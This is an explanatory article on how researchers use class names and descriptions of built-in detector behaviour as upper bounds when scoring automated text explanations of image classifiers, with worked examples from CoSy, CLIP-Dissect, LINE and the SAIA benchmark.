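# Ground-truth labels and descriptions as upper bounds for explanations of image classifiers

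## Why explanation scores need an upper bound

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "vase" or "sea lion". It is hard to follow how a classifier arrives at its answer, and several automated methods now write short texts describing what it responds to. Researchers score these texts. To help interpret the scores, they often also score a text that they know or assume to be right, and call the result the upper bound, meaning the highest score anyone should expect from a method. This comparison is useful, but the term "upper bound" slightly overstates what it establishes.

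### Classifiers, units and what a text can explain

Modern image classifiers are neural networks, which calculate in layers. The earlier layers turn the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The last layer turns the feature vector into a class score for each class (called a logit in technical papers), and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Many of the classifiers in this research learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so they produce 1,000 class scores for every image.

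Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define a unit in such a network broadly, as anything that turns an image into a single number, such as one neuron or a weighted combination of several. An output unit gives the score for one class, and its intended function is known because engineers trained it to detect that class. A hidden unit lies in an earlier layer and has no assigned function, so whatever it responds to is a by-product of training.

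A text can explain one decision, one unit, or a classifier's general reliance on some feature. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) explains a single decision about a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch. Two older methods explained the prediction with "feeding on ground" and "birdseed", and the new one with "orange mottled plumage". *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes a hidden unit whose first candidate labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", before a longer search led to the final label, "weightlifting". *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) examines general reliance. Its agent, a language model that runs its own experiments, found that a detector for self-driving cars relies on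 crosswalks to detect pedestrians. An explanation of one decision concerns one image, while the other two kinds have to hold across many images, so researchers can test them on new ones.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A vase detector might give high scores to vases with flowers in them and low scores to empty vases. The explanation "It responds to flowers in the vase" would then be correct, even though it sounds like a mistake. Most people would prefer the explanation "It responds to a narrow neck, a round body and a glazed surface," because it describes a vase, but testing the detector on an empty glazed vase would show that this explanation is wrong.

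The first text has plausibility and the second has faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers often confused the two, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged them to keep the two apart. They thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, and gave the example of a judge who trusts the reasons given with a prediction about reoffending. They also argued that people cannot grade faithfulness by eye, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and that correct answers supplied by people push a test towards what the model *should* do.

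The vase detector is hypothetical but realistic. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) shows an older method explaining a "cat" prediction with the word "cushions". The picture did contain cushions, but they had little to do with the prediction, which the paper's new method traced to the cat's whisker spots.

Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness to be a matter of degree, and a numerical score allows that, but what the score measures is less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, points out that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly. Researchers therefore assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The same problem applies to image classifiers.

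### What a score of 0.80 leaves open

A scoring procedure is the full set of steps that turn an explanation into a number. Li and colleagues, for example, take a text and generate ten images that should get a high response from the classifier if the text is right, and ten that should get a low one. They run all twenty through the classifier and use a threshold to sort its responses into high and low. The score is the share of correct predictions.

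Suppose that a method's text about the vase detector scores 0.80 in such a test, or 16 correct predictions out of 20. The four misses could have come from something other than errors in the text, so the score doesn't show that the text is about four-fifths right.

The image generator may have left out the flowers. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) also use generated images to score texts in *CoSy*, a widely used benchmark. They acknowledge that a generator can fail on concepts missing from its training data and on abstract ones such as "white objects". Zaigrajew and colleagues use a generator to search for labels, and CoSy uses one to score them. When they changed their generator so that it no longer matched CoSy's, their CoSy scores fell. The two versions did about equally well on a second measure that uses no generated images, so at least part of the fall seems to have come from the test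 and not from the labels.

Some procedures also use a judge, a second model that decides whether an image shows the thing in question or which of two texts is better. The judge's errors affect the score too, as does a badly placed threshold.

An explanation may also score low because the unit itself is hard to describe, which is not a fault in the explanation method. *DUNE* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. "Dogs" is true of this unit but leaves out violins and oceans, and it is hard to think of a short phrase that would do better.

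Even if all these steps worked perfectly, a score of 0.80 would mean different things on different scales. CoSy reports an AUC, which is the probability that a generated image of the concept gets a higher response than an ordinary control image. Guessing gives 0.5, and Kopf and colleagues found that correct class names averaged 0.98 or 0.99 on output units, so 0.80 is mediocre on this scale. Another common measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the image area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where either is true. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) computed the best possible explanations of hidden units within a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. In one network, among the units for which their result differed from that of an earlier search, the best explanations averaged an IoU of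 0.077, so 0.80 would be exceptionally high.

CoSy's second measure has no maximum. It takes the unit's average response to the generated images, subtracts its average response to the control images, and divides the difference by the spread of the control responses. Correct class names scored an average of 6.46 on one network and 13.12 on another. A score of 6 would therefore be close to the best one could expect on the first network, but less than half the best one could expect on the second.

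### The two reference points

A lower baseline and an upper bound make an explanation method's score interpretable. The lower baseline is the score of a random, shuffled or absent explanation. The upper bound is the score of a ground-truth text, which may be the name of the class an output unit was trained to detect, a description of a behaviour researchers built into the model, or a description written by people. Both must come from the same procedure as the method's score.

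Kopf and colleagues found that correct class names averaged an AUC of 0.98 on one network, while randomly chosen names averaged 0.47. Nearly all of the scale's useful range lies between those two numbers, and a score is much harder to interpret when only one of them is known. In their 2026 paper, Yamauchi and colleagues measure how strongly a class score rises when they push the feature vector in the direction of a text. For one network, the average was −0.088 for random texts and 0.161 for their own method. The method clearly beats chance, but without a ground-truth text in the comparison, readers cannot tell whether 0.161 is close to the best achievable score or well below it.

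In the vase detector example, suppose a random text scores 0.50 and the correct one, "It responds to vases that hold flowers", scores 0.85. Since the correct text's content is right, its shortfall of 0.15 must come from the generator, the threshold or the detector's own inconsistency. That leaves only the gap between 0.80 and 0.85 to attribute to the method, which is a single image in a test with twenty images. (Putting the baseline at 0 and the upper bound at 1 turns the method's 0.80 into a normalised score.) Attributing the whole gap to the method assumes that the procedure treats both texts alike. If the generator is good at flowers and bad at whatever the method's text mentions, part of the 0.05 also comes from the generator.

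### Why the upper bound is not a maximum

A little notation helps here. Let S(e) be the score of a text e, let S(g) be the score of the ground-truth text g, and let S* be the highest score that any text could get under the same procedure. Then

S(g) ≤ S* ≤ the top of the scale.

The first half holds because g is one of the texts, so the highest score over all texts is at least S(g). The second half holds because, where the scale has a top, no score can exceed it. Neither half implies that S(g) is above the methods' scores. S(g) is a lower bound on the highest attainable score. It is an upper bound on the methods' scores only if S(g) = S*, that is, if the true text is also the best-scoring text. The truth of g does not guarantee this, because it depends on the scoring procedure.

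The scores in this table are invented.

| Text about the vase detector | Is it right? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It responds to photographs taken at night" (random text) | No | 0.50 |
| "It responds to glazed vases with narrow necks" | No, but it sounds likely | 0.55 |
| "It responds to vases on a set dinner table" (a method's text) | Partly, since such vases often hold flowers | 0.80 |
| "It responds to vases that hold flowers" (ground truth) | Yes | 0.85 |
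| "It responds to vases that hold a huge bouquet of red roses" | Too narrow, since any flowers will do | 0.95 |

Here S(g) is 0.85 and S* is at least 0.95. The text about roses describes the detector less accurately than the ground truth does, but it scores higher because of the images it produces. The generator sometimes draws a single thin stem when the prompt asks for flowers, and the detector barely responds to it. A prompt for a huge bouquet produces an image filled with flowers. A method that returned the text about roses would therefore exceed the "upper bound" with a less accurate description.

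Something like this can happen in real tests. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scoring with generated images favours texts that are too specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) considers a language-model unit that is active only on "2000" and shows that the text "year 2000 and 2001" can, with high probability, get a perfect score from a popular procedure. Where the score is people's preference, *Harnessing the Power of Multi-Task Pretraining for Ground-Truth Level Natural Language Explanations* (2022) reports that participants preferred generated explanations to the ground-truth ones on two of three datasets.

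Ties are a milder problem, because S(g) is the maximum score but a method can also reach it with the wrong text. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine six test images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on pets. Recall, the share of the unit's active images that fit the text, is a perfect 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of images fitting the text on which the unit is active, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Of the three measures they compare, only IoU gives "pet" the top score alone.

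Researchers can sometimes calculate S* directly instead of relying on S(g). La Rosa and Gilpin did so for explanations that join a few concepts from a fixed vocabulary with "and", "or" and "and not". They found that the standard search had missed the optimal explanation for 9% of units in one network and 39% in another, usually returning one with a lower score, though the average differences were small. They also note that without a length limit the maximum score would approach 1, but the explanation would be too long to be useful. S* therefore depends on which texts are permitted, and the inequality requires g to be one of them. This restriction matters in practice, since a language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average when Zaigrajew and colleagues let it propose labels beyond their starting vocabulary. With free text, researchers cannot try every sentence, so S*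 remains unknown and they have to use S(g) in its place.

### Answer key or competing entry

Researchers use ground-truth texts in two quite different ways, and papers do not always keep them apart.

One use of ground truth is as an answer key. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) took output units, whose class names are known, and measured how close each generated label came to the class name in a sentence-embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie near each other. If the class is "sea lion", a label such as "seal" should score well. This method is inexpensive and needs no human raters, but it compares only two texts and doesn't involve the classifier. The ground truth compared with itself would get a perfect similarity of 1 however consistently the unit responded to its class, so that score doesn't show what is attainable. In a later paper with Yan, Oikarinen and Weng criticize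 answer keys in general for assuming that each unit has a single correct description and that somebody can find it. They doubt this for many real units, which may respond to several unrelated things or to a visual pattern that has no name.

The other use of the ground-truth text is to score it as a competing entry, with the same generator, classifier and threshold as every other text. Only this use yields an upper bound, because only here do the same faults in the procedure affect both the ground truth and the methods.

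Li and colleagues use ground-truth descriptions of their detectors in two ways. On the twenty-image test, these descriptions scored below the top of the scale, and the agent's descriptions came closer to that score with each round of revision. Separately, the researchers gave a language model the ground-truth description and two candidates and asked which candidate was closer in meaning. This second test can rank the agent against its rivals, but it cannot show how much room for improvement is left because it does not score the ground truth.

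## Class labels as the upper bound

Tests of explanation methods usually start with output units, because their correct labels are already known. People sorted the ImageNet training photographs into 1,000 named classes, and the classifier has one output unit for each class, so nobody has to write new descriptions.

Treating the name as the right explanation also assumes that the unit learned to detect what its trainers intended, and that one or two words describe what it detects well enough.

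### Class names as an answer key

In 2022, *CLIP-Dissect* reported an early numerical test of this kind and introduced the method of the same name. The method starts from a collection of images and a list of candidate words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one space, scores how well each word fits each image. The method then records the unit's response to every image and chooses the word that best fits the images that produce the strongest responses.

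Oikarinen and Weng compared it with two other methods. Network Dissection measures the overlap between the image regions where a unit is active and regions that people have outlined and named in the Broden dataset. MILAN, which was trained on human annotations, generates free-text descriptions. They mainly measured the similarity between each label and the class name, using two text models, CLIP's own and mpnet. Where the class name was on the candidate list, they also counted how many units got exactly the right name. The table gives the average similarities for the output units of one ImageNet classifier.

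| Method | Candidate labels | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (mpnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden concepts | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | Free text | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 words | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1,000 class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Most of CLIP-Dissect's shortfall came from its word list. With the class names as candidates, its score on the mpnet measure rose from 0.53 to 0.97, and it found exactly the right name for 95% of units. The two text models rank the rival methods differently, so small differences on these scales mean little. In a fairer comparison, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both chose from the Broden concepts to label a scene-recognition network. That list contained 267 of the network's 365 class names, and CLIP-Dissect got 58% of those units exactly right, against 44% for Network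 Dissection.

The results may overstate how well CLIP-Dissect works, because Oikarinen and Weng used the same output units to choose its formula for matching words to units. They compared four formulas and kept the one that did best overall. With ImageNet photographs, the share of exact matches ranged from 16% to 95% depending on the formula. A method tuned on output units could do less well on hidden ones.

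Still, a known class name can be a better check than a person looking at images. When the researchers ran the method on CIFAR-100, an image collection with no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It labelled two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, though a person who saw only those pictures would have marked both labels wrong.

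### How CoSy scores a class name

To find out what a class name scores in a test that involves the classifier, Kopf and colleagues put class names through CoSy, their benchmark based on generated images. It has three steps:

1. A text-to-image model, Stable Diffusion XL, draws 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the text.
2. The classifier processes these images and a large set of control images, usually real photographs from all its classes. The benchmark records the unit's response to each one.
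3. Two formulas compare the responses to the generated images with the responses to the control images.

Let a stand for a response to one of n control images, and b for a response to one of m generated images. Then

AUC = (number of pairs in which a < b) ÷ (n × m)

MAD = (average of b − average of a) ÷ (standard deviation of a)

Suppose the vase unit's responses are 2, 4 and 6 to three control images, and 5, 8 and 11 to three images generated from "vase". The 5 exceeds two of the control responses, and the 8 and the 11 exceed all three, so the generated image has the larger response in eight of the nine pairs and the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The average response is 8 for the generated images and 4 for the controls, and the standard deviation of the control responses is 2, so the mean activation difference (MAD) is (8 − 4)/2 = 2. If the strongest response were 29 instead of 11, the MAD would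 rise to 5 but the AUC would stay at 0.89, because AUC depends only on which response in each pair is larger.

Kopf and colleagues chose 50 output units at random in each of four ImageNet classifiers. They scored each unit's own class name and, for comparison, randomly chosen class names.

| Classifier | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
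| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The pattern held in two further checks. The control images include real photographs of the unit's own class, which could lower the true name's score. Removing them left the true names' AUCs unchanged to two decimals and raised their MADs slightly, from 6.46 to 6.59 on ResNet18 and from 13.12 to 14.7 on ViT-B/16. The researchers also redrew the images for six classes with ten random seeds, and the AUC stayed close to its average of 0.998.

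The averages hide some failures. The true names' scores on ResNet18 have a standard deviation of 0.09. Since no AUC can exceed 1, fifty scores averaging 0.98 can vary that much only if at least one is below 0.7. Random names' scores vary even more, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so a high-scoring random name can match a low-scoring true one. The upper bound is therefore much more dependable as an average over many units than for a single unit.

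### An easy test for class names

A random class name is usually very wrong, so it is easy to beat. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) describes a unit that detects golden retrievers and a method that labels it "pembroke", another dog breed. If none of the control images show dogs, the wrong label can score about as well as the right one.

CoSy's control images include dogs, but too few to solve the problem. Dog breeds make up 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose the golden retriever unit responds less to generated pembrokes than to any real dog, but more than to any control image without a dog. "Pembroke" would then get an AUC of about 0.88, because about 88% of the control images don't show a dog. For a class with fewer similar classes, a wrong but similar label could score even higher. Hoang and colleagues propose harder controls. They ask a language model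 for concepts in the same category as the label, such as other dog breeds, and generate the control images from those. "Pembroke" should score poorly on that test, because the controls would include golden retrievers.

Class names also suit the image generator unusually well. Most ImageNet classes are concrete objects, and Kopf and colleagues chose the combination of generator and prompt that produced images most like real photographs of ImageNet classes. The units responded slightly more strongly to the generated images than to real photographs of the same class. MILAN, by contrast, often produces texts such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard to depict, and the researchers think this contributed significantly to its low scores. A score of 0.98 is therefore a reasonable upper bound for texts that name an object, but a correct description of something more abstract might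 score well below that.

The next step is to compare the true names' scores with the methods' scores on the same layer. Kopf and colleagues ran four methods on the output layer of ResNet18, but they present the results only as a plot. CLIP-Dissect scored well, as did INVERT, which looks for the dataset label that best separates the unit's strong responses from its weak ones. MILAN and FALCON, which takes its labels from image captions, scored poorly.

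CLIP-Dissect and INVERT could both choose from a list that included the dataset's own class names. Whenever they pick the right name, their explanation is identical to the ground truth and automatically matches the upper bound. Exact numbers for these two methods would therefore measure how often they pick the right name from a list, and we could learn little from them about methods that have to generate their own descriptions.

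### Hidden units have no class name

Newer methods have mostly shifted to hidden units. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, starts with ten class names, five that seem to fit the unit and five chosen at random. A language model uses their scores to propose a new label, Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of it, and the label's score is the unit's average response to those images. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarise the best labels, LINE selects the label with the highest score. It guides the search by average response because AUC often reaches its maximum and then can't distinguish a good label from a better one.

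Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address a different weakness, which is that many methods use only the images that a unit responds to most. These images often contain things unrelated to the response. For one unit, almost all the top images showed spiders, and existing methods gave it labels such as "spider" and "garden spider", but one top image showed a web with no spider.

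Their method pairs each top image with a similar image that gets a weak response, and removes what the two have in common. If p is the CLIP vector of the top image and q that of its partner, both of length 1, the method calculates

v = p − γ(p · q)q

where p · q measures how similar the two images are and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. It combines these vectors over 30 pairs and picks the text that lies closest to the result, which for this unit was "spider web". Removing too much can backfire. An elephant unit got the label "elephant tree", which is a plant, because the paired images showed other animals and the subtraction removed most of what was animal-like. Setting γ to 0.5 brought back "African elephant".

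Neither paper scores a true label alongside the methods it compares, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. Bouanani and colleagues report a unit's average response to generated images as a percentage of its strongest response to any real image. On ResNet50, their method reached 41% and CLIP-Dissect 39% when both could choose from the longest list of candidate labels. Even a perfect label would probably score below 100%, because the measure compares an average with a maximum, but we don't know whether it would score 45% or 90%.

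It is tempting to borrow the missing upper bound from the output layer of the same network. CoSy's two measures show what goes wrong:

| Classifier | Measure | LINE on hidden units | True names on output units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | AUC | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | MAD | 4.76 | 6.46 |
| ViT-B/16 | AUC | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | MAD | 2.12 | 13.12 |

LINE's labels have an almost perfect AUC on both networks, but their MAD is about three-quarters of the bound borrowed from class labels on ResNet18 and only a sixth of it on ViT-B/16. LINE is probably not that much worse at describing ViT-B/16. Training pushes the score of the correct class far above the others, but it does not push hidden units apart as directly, so a hidden unit in ViT-B/16 may not be able to reach a MAD of 13 with any text.

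Using a class name to label a hidden unit works no better. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that hidden units strongly connected to an output unit tend to have labels similar to its class name. But the correlation between connection strength and similarity was only 0.12 over all two million connections, and 0.26 among the strongest 50,000. The hidden units' labels also came from CLIP-Dissect, so using this pattern to grade CLIP-Dissect would be circular. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested a version of LINE that returns the best class name from its starting list. Its average AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.95 for the full method. A class name is often a decent label for a hidden unit, but another label frequently scores higher.

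### Ambiguous names

Even for an output unit, the class name can be a poor prompt. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A prompt containing only the word doesn't specify which one the generator should draw, so at least one of the two units will probably get a misleadingly low upper bound.

One of LINE's results looks like a case of this. LINE labeled a hidden unit in ResNet50 "organ", which as an ImageNet class name means the musical instrument. The unit responded more strongly to LINE's own images for "organ" than to those for the runner-up, "gong". Under CoSy, however, "organ" scored an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while CLIP-Dissect's label for the same unit, "gong", scored 0.97. Zaigrajew and colleagues don't discuss the example, but a plausible explanation is that CoSy's close-up prompt produced images of body parts.

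A longer text, such as "crane, a tall wading bird", would often help. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct ground truths, recommends formulating several for the same problem and comparing the results. For an output unit, researchers could score the bare class name, the name with a short definition, and the name with its broader category. If the three scores differ widely, the wording is affecting the upper bound, and a single figure would be misleading. Researchers would have to expand the methods' labels in the same way, since the answer "crane" is just as ambiguous when a method produces it.

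### Misclassified images

Class names have a different problem when the text has to explain a single decision. If a classifier labels a photograph of a vase "pitcher", the correct label, "vase", can't explain that prediction. A useful explanation might be "a curved handle", if a shadow on the vase looks like one. In a test that measures how much a text raises the score of the predicted class, the correct label could even lower that score, and almost any method would then exceed the "upper bound".

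Using the predicted class name, "pitcher", removes the contradiction but makes an odd ground truth. It would probably score very well, because it names the class whose score the test measures, but it would tell readers nothing, since they already know the prediction. The same is true when the classifier is right. For the photograph of the finch, "brambling" only restates the decision, while "orange mottled plumage" at least gives a reason for it. Researchers could leave out the misclassified images, but those are often the ones people most want explained.

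### What a unit was trained for and what it uses

The most serious difficulty is that a class name describes what a unit is meant to detect, not the cues it relies on. The vase detector that responds mainly to vases with flowers is still named "vase". If the image generator usually puts flowers in its vases, "vase" will score highly and the mismatch will go unnoticed. If it usually produces empty vases, "vase" will score badly, and the correct description, which mentions flowers, will score above the upper bound.

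Real classifiers do pick up such cues. Zaigrajew and colleagues applied LINE to hidden units from Salient ImageNet, a dataset that separates the features associated with each class into those that belong to the object and those that tend to accompany it. LINE labelled three of the five accompanying features they examined for the class "seat belt" as "car mirror". LINE's labels could be wrong, but this one is plausible, since most photographs of seat belts are taken inside a car. If the class label were treated as the correct answer, "car mirror" would score poorly as an explanation of the "seat belt" unit, even if the unit did depend on car mirrors.

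A low score can therefore reflect the classifier as much as the explanation method. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) make this argument about heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision. They trained a network to recognise diseases in chest X-rays and compared its heatmaps with areas that radiologists had outlined. They then trained the network further in two ways, once to move the heatmaps into the outlined areas and once to move them out. The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's strongest point falls inside the outline.

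| Condition | Version of the network | Accuracy (AUC) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Heatmaps moved in | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Heatmaps moved out | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Widened central chest | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Heatmaps moved in | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Heatmaps moved out | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The networks were about equally accurate and all the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, yet its hit rate for the widened chest ranged from 0.00 to 0.93. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that a comparison with human ground truth primarily evaluates the model. That may go too far, because they trained the networks directly on the heatmaps, which could have changed what Grad-CAM displays more than what the networks use. The experiment does show that the score depends on both the network and the explanation method, so it cannot be attributed to the method alone.

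CoSy's results for class names also show that an upper bound from one network is no guide to another. The average MAD of true class names is about twice as high on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet18, although the names are equally correct for both networks. Even within a single network, a method can outscore the class name without exploiting a flaw in the test. For example, "seat belt beside a car mirror" may outscore "seat belt" because it describes the unit better, which researchers can check by showing the classifier seat belts with no mirror in view.

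## Descriptions of built-in behaviour as the upper bound

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between what a detector is for and what it does by building the behaviour themselves. If they program a bird detector to favour birds on beaches, they already know the right description and don't have to infer it from the detector's responses. This is the most reliable ground truth for explanations, though it is slightly less reliable than it sounds.

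The main example for image models is the benchmark Li and colleagues built to test their Self-reflective Automated Interpretability Agent (SAIA). It contains 130 object detectors with 18 types of built-in reliance.

### A bird detector that favours beaches

Each detector combines two existing networks. The first, Grounding DINO, finds objects named in a text prompt and scores its confidence in them. The second checks for the attribute. This is usually SigLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, but for age and gender it is FairFace, which estimates both from faces. The bird detector works as follows:

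1. Grounding DINO looks for a bird. If it finds none, the detector returns a random score between 0 and 0.1.
2. If there is a bird, SigLIP checks whether the setting is a beach.
3. On a beach, the detector returns Grounding DINO's score unchanged. Anywhere else, it returns that score multiplied by (1 − α).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the reliance is. If Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.80, the detector's score stays at 0.80 on a beach. In a forest it falls to 0.40 if α is 0.5, and to 0.08 if α is 0.9, which is no higher than an image without a bird might get.

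The paper is inconsistent about α. The main text describes it as the factor that multiplies the score, so a high α would mean weak reliance, but then describes higher values as stronger reliance. The appendix labels α = 1.0 "no discount" but reports that accuracy collapses once α passes 0.5. The formula that fits the results is the one with (1 − α), from the conference poster by Li and colleagues. The label "no discount" presumably belongs to α = 0.

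The 18 types cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. One detector, for vases, relies on flowers, much like the hypothetical one earlier. Thirty others reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that favours aprons worn by men. These are useful because a language model might guess "worn by women" for an apron detector without running any experiments.

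### The predictiveness score

Li and colleagues call their twenty-image test the predictiveness score. A language model writes the image prompts from the description, and the score is the share of the twenty images that come out high or low as predicted.

For "it favours birds on beaches", the first ten prompts describe birds on beaches and the other ten describe birds elsewhere. If nine of the beach images score high and eight of the others score low, the predictiveness is 17/20, or 0.85.

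Every prompt includes a bird, so a description gets no credit for naming the class. That makes the test harder than CoSy, where the class name alone is enough for a nearly perfect AUC. An irrelevant description should score about 0.5. For example, if "it favours birds that face left" is irrelevant and a share q of all bird images score high, about 10q of the predictions in the first group will be correct and about 10(1 − q) in the second, for a total of about 10 out of 20 whatever q is.

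Li and colleagues compared five sources of descriptions. One follows MAIA, an earlier agent designed to run its own experiments on vision models (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*).

| Source | How it arrives at a description |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | The researchers describe the reliance they built in |
| SAIA | Runs experiments, tests its conclusion and tries again if the test goes badly, for up to ten rounds |
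| MAIA-style agent | Has the same tools and language model as SAIA, but stops at its first conclusion |
| Best of ten | Runs ten MAIA-style agents and keeps the description with the highest predictiveness |
| MILAN-style method | Describes the images that score highest, without experiments |

The predictiveness results appear only as plots, in both the main text and the appendix, so exact averages are not available. The order is the same for α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. SAIA comes closest to the ground truth, and the MAIA-style agent, the best of ten and the MILAN-style method all stay well below SAIA. Scores are lower throughout at α = 0.5, where SAIA also takes more rounds to level off. Most runs stop after two to four rounds.

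The most informative comparison is with the best-of-ten ensemble, which makes ten attempts and selects the best using the same measure on which the methods are compared. SAIA still scores higher, so learning from failed tests seems to help more than trying again.

However, SAIA has an advantage over the ground-truth description, which the researchers wrote without practising on a similar test. SAIA's self-test is almost the same as the final test. A language model writes ten prompts for each group, and SAIA checks whether the detector's average scores are far enough apart. The images are new each time, so SAIA can't memorise them, but it can learn which wordings the image generator renders well. Some of its progress towards the upper bound may therefore come from fitting the test.

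The comparison by a language-model judge is a partial check, because it compares the meaning of the descriptions without using images. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the ground truth than a rival's in about 60% of comparisons, and the preference was weaker at α = 0.5. Guessing would give 50%, so SAIA's descriptions seem modestly more accurate.

SAIA scored lower on the detectors with reversed stereotypes than on the ordinary demographic ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's priors narrow its hypotheses. The image generator could also be the cause, since it almost always draws a man when the prompt asks for "a person wearing a tie". Comparing SAIA's scores with those of the ground-truth descriptions on these detectors alone would help separate the two explanations, because a fault in the generator should lower both.

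### Why the upper bound falls when the reliance is weaker

"It favours birds on beaches" is equally true at α = 0.5 and α = 0.9, but it predicts less at 0.5. Grounding DINO doesn't give every bird the same score. A large bird in clear view might get 0.9 and a small, partly hidden one 0.4. With those invented limits, the detector's scores would be:

| Reliance | Birds on beaches | Birds elsewhere |
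|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.20 to 0.45 |

At α = 0.9, any threshold between 0.09 and 0.40 separates the two groups perfectly. At α = 0.5 the ranges overlap, so a clearly visible bird in a forest can outscore a half-hidden one on a beach, and no threshold can be relied on to sort every image correctly. In general, if L is the lowest score that Grounding DINO gives a bird and H the highest, one threshold can always separate the groups only if

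(1 − α)H < L, or equivalently α > 1 − L/H

With L = 0.4 and H = 0.9, α has to exceed 0.56.

The appendix shows a similar change in the real benchmark. When the attribute is missing, a discount of up to 0.3 lowers the detectors' accuracy by less than five percentage points. By α = 0.7, accuracy for the colour-dependent detectors is below 0.20. At α = 0.9 a detector therefore nearly ignores objects that lack its attribute, whereas at 0.5 it still recognises many of them.

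The upper bound therefore depends partly on how strongly the detector behaves as described. A method that scores 0.75 at α = 0.5 may be closer to the best achievable score than one that scores 0.80 at α = 0.9, and pooling the two settings would hide this.

### Why the upper bound stays below 1

Even when the reliance is strong, the true description doesn't get a perfect score. One reason is that the attribute detector makes mistakes. The researchers wanted a detector that favours beaches, but theirs favours whatever SigLIP matches to a description of a beach. If SigLIP accepts a sandy riverbank as a match, the detector will give a bird there its full score. The ground-truth description will predict a low score, so it is slightly wrong about how the detector behaves.

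The generator can also fail to draw what the prompt asks for. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often attached attributes to the wrong part of a picture, and that a related editing model struggled with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Some of these failures raise the score. If the generator leaves out the bird, the detector returns a score below 0.1, which counts as an error in the beach group but as a correct prediction in the other.

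The threshold adds errors of its own. A small bird on a beach may score below it only because Grounding DINO assigned the bird low confidence.

An agent can work around some of these problems during its investigation. Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with blank ones, so that the generator drew unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the fault in 80% of the corrupted trials. They also took a tie detector that relies on men and changed "a person" in SAIA's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, because it had few women for comparison. A finished description, including the ground truth, can't adapt in this way when a bad image counts against it.

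### Detectors that rely on two attributes

Li and colleagues built ten more detectors with two attributes each. Five require both attributes; one of these, for example, favours benches that are wooden *and* on a beach. The other five require only one, and the corresponding bench detector favours benches that are wooden *or* on a beach.

| Rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
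| Both required | MAIA-style | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Both required | SAIA | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Either is enough | MAIA-style | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Either is enough | SAIA | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Each rule has five detectors, so 80% is four detectors and 20% is one. The samples are tiny, but the difference between the two rules makes sense given how SAIA tests itself.

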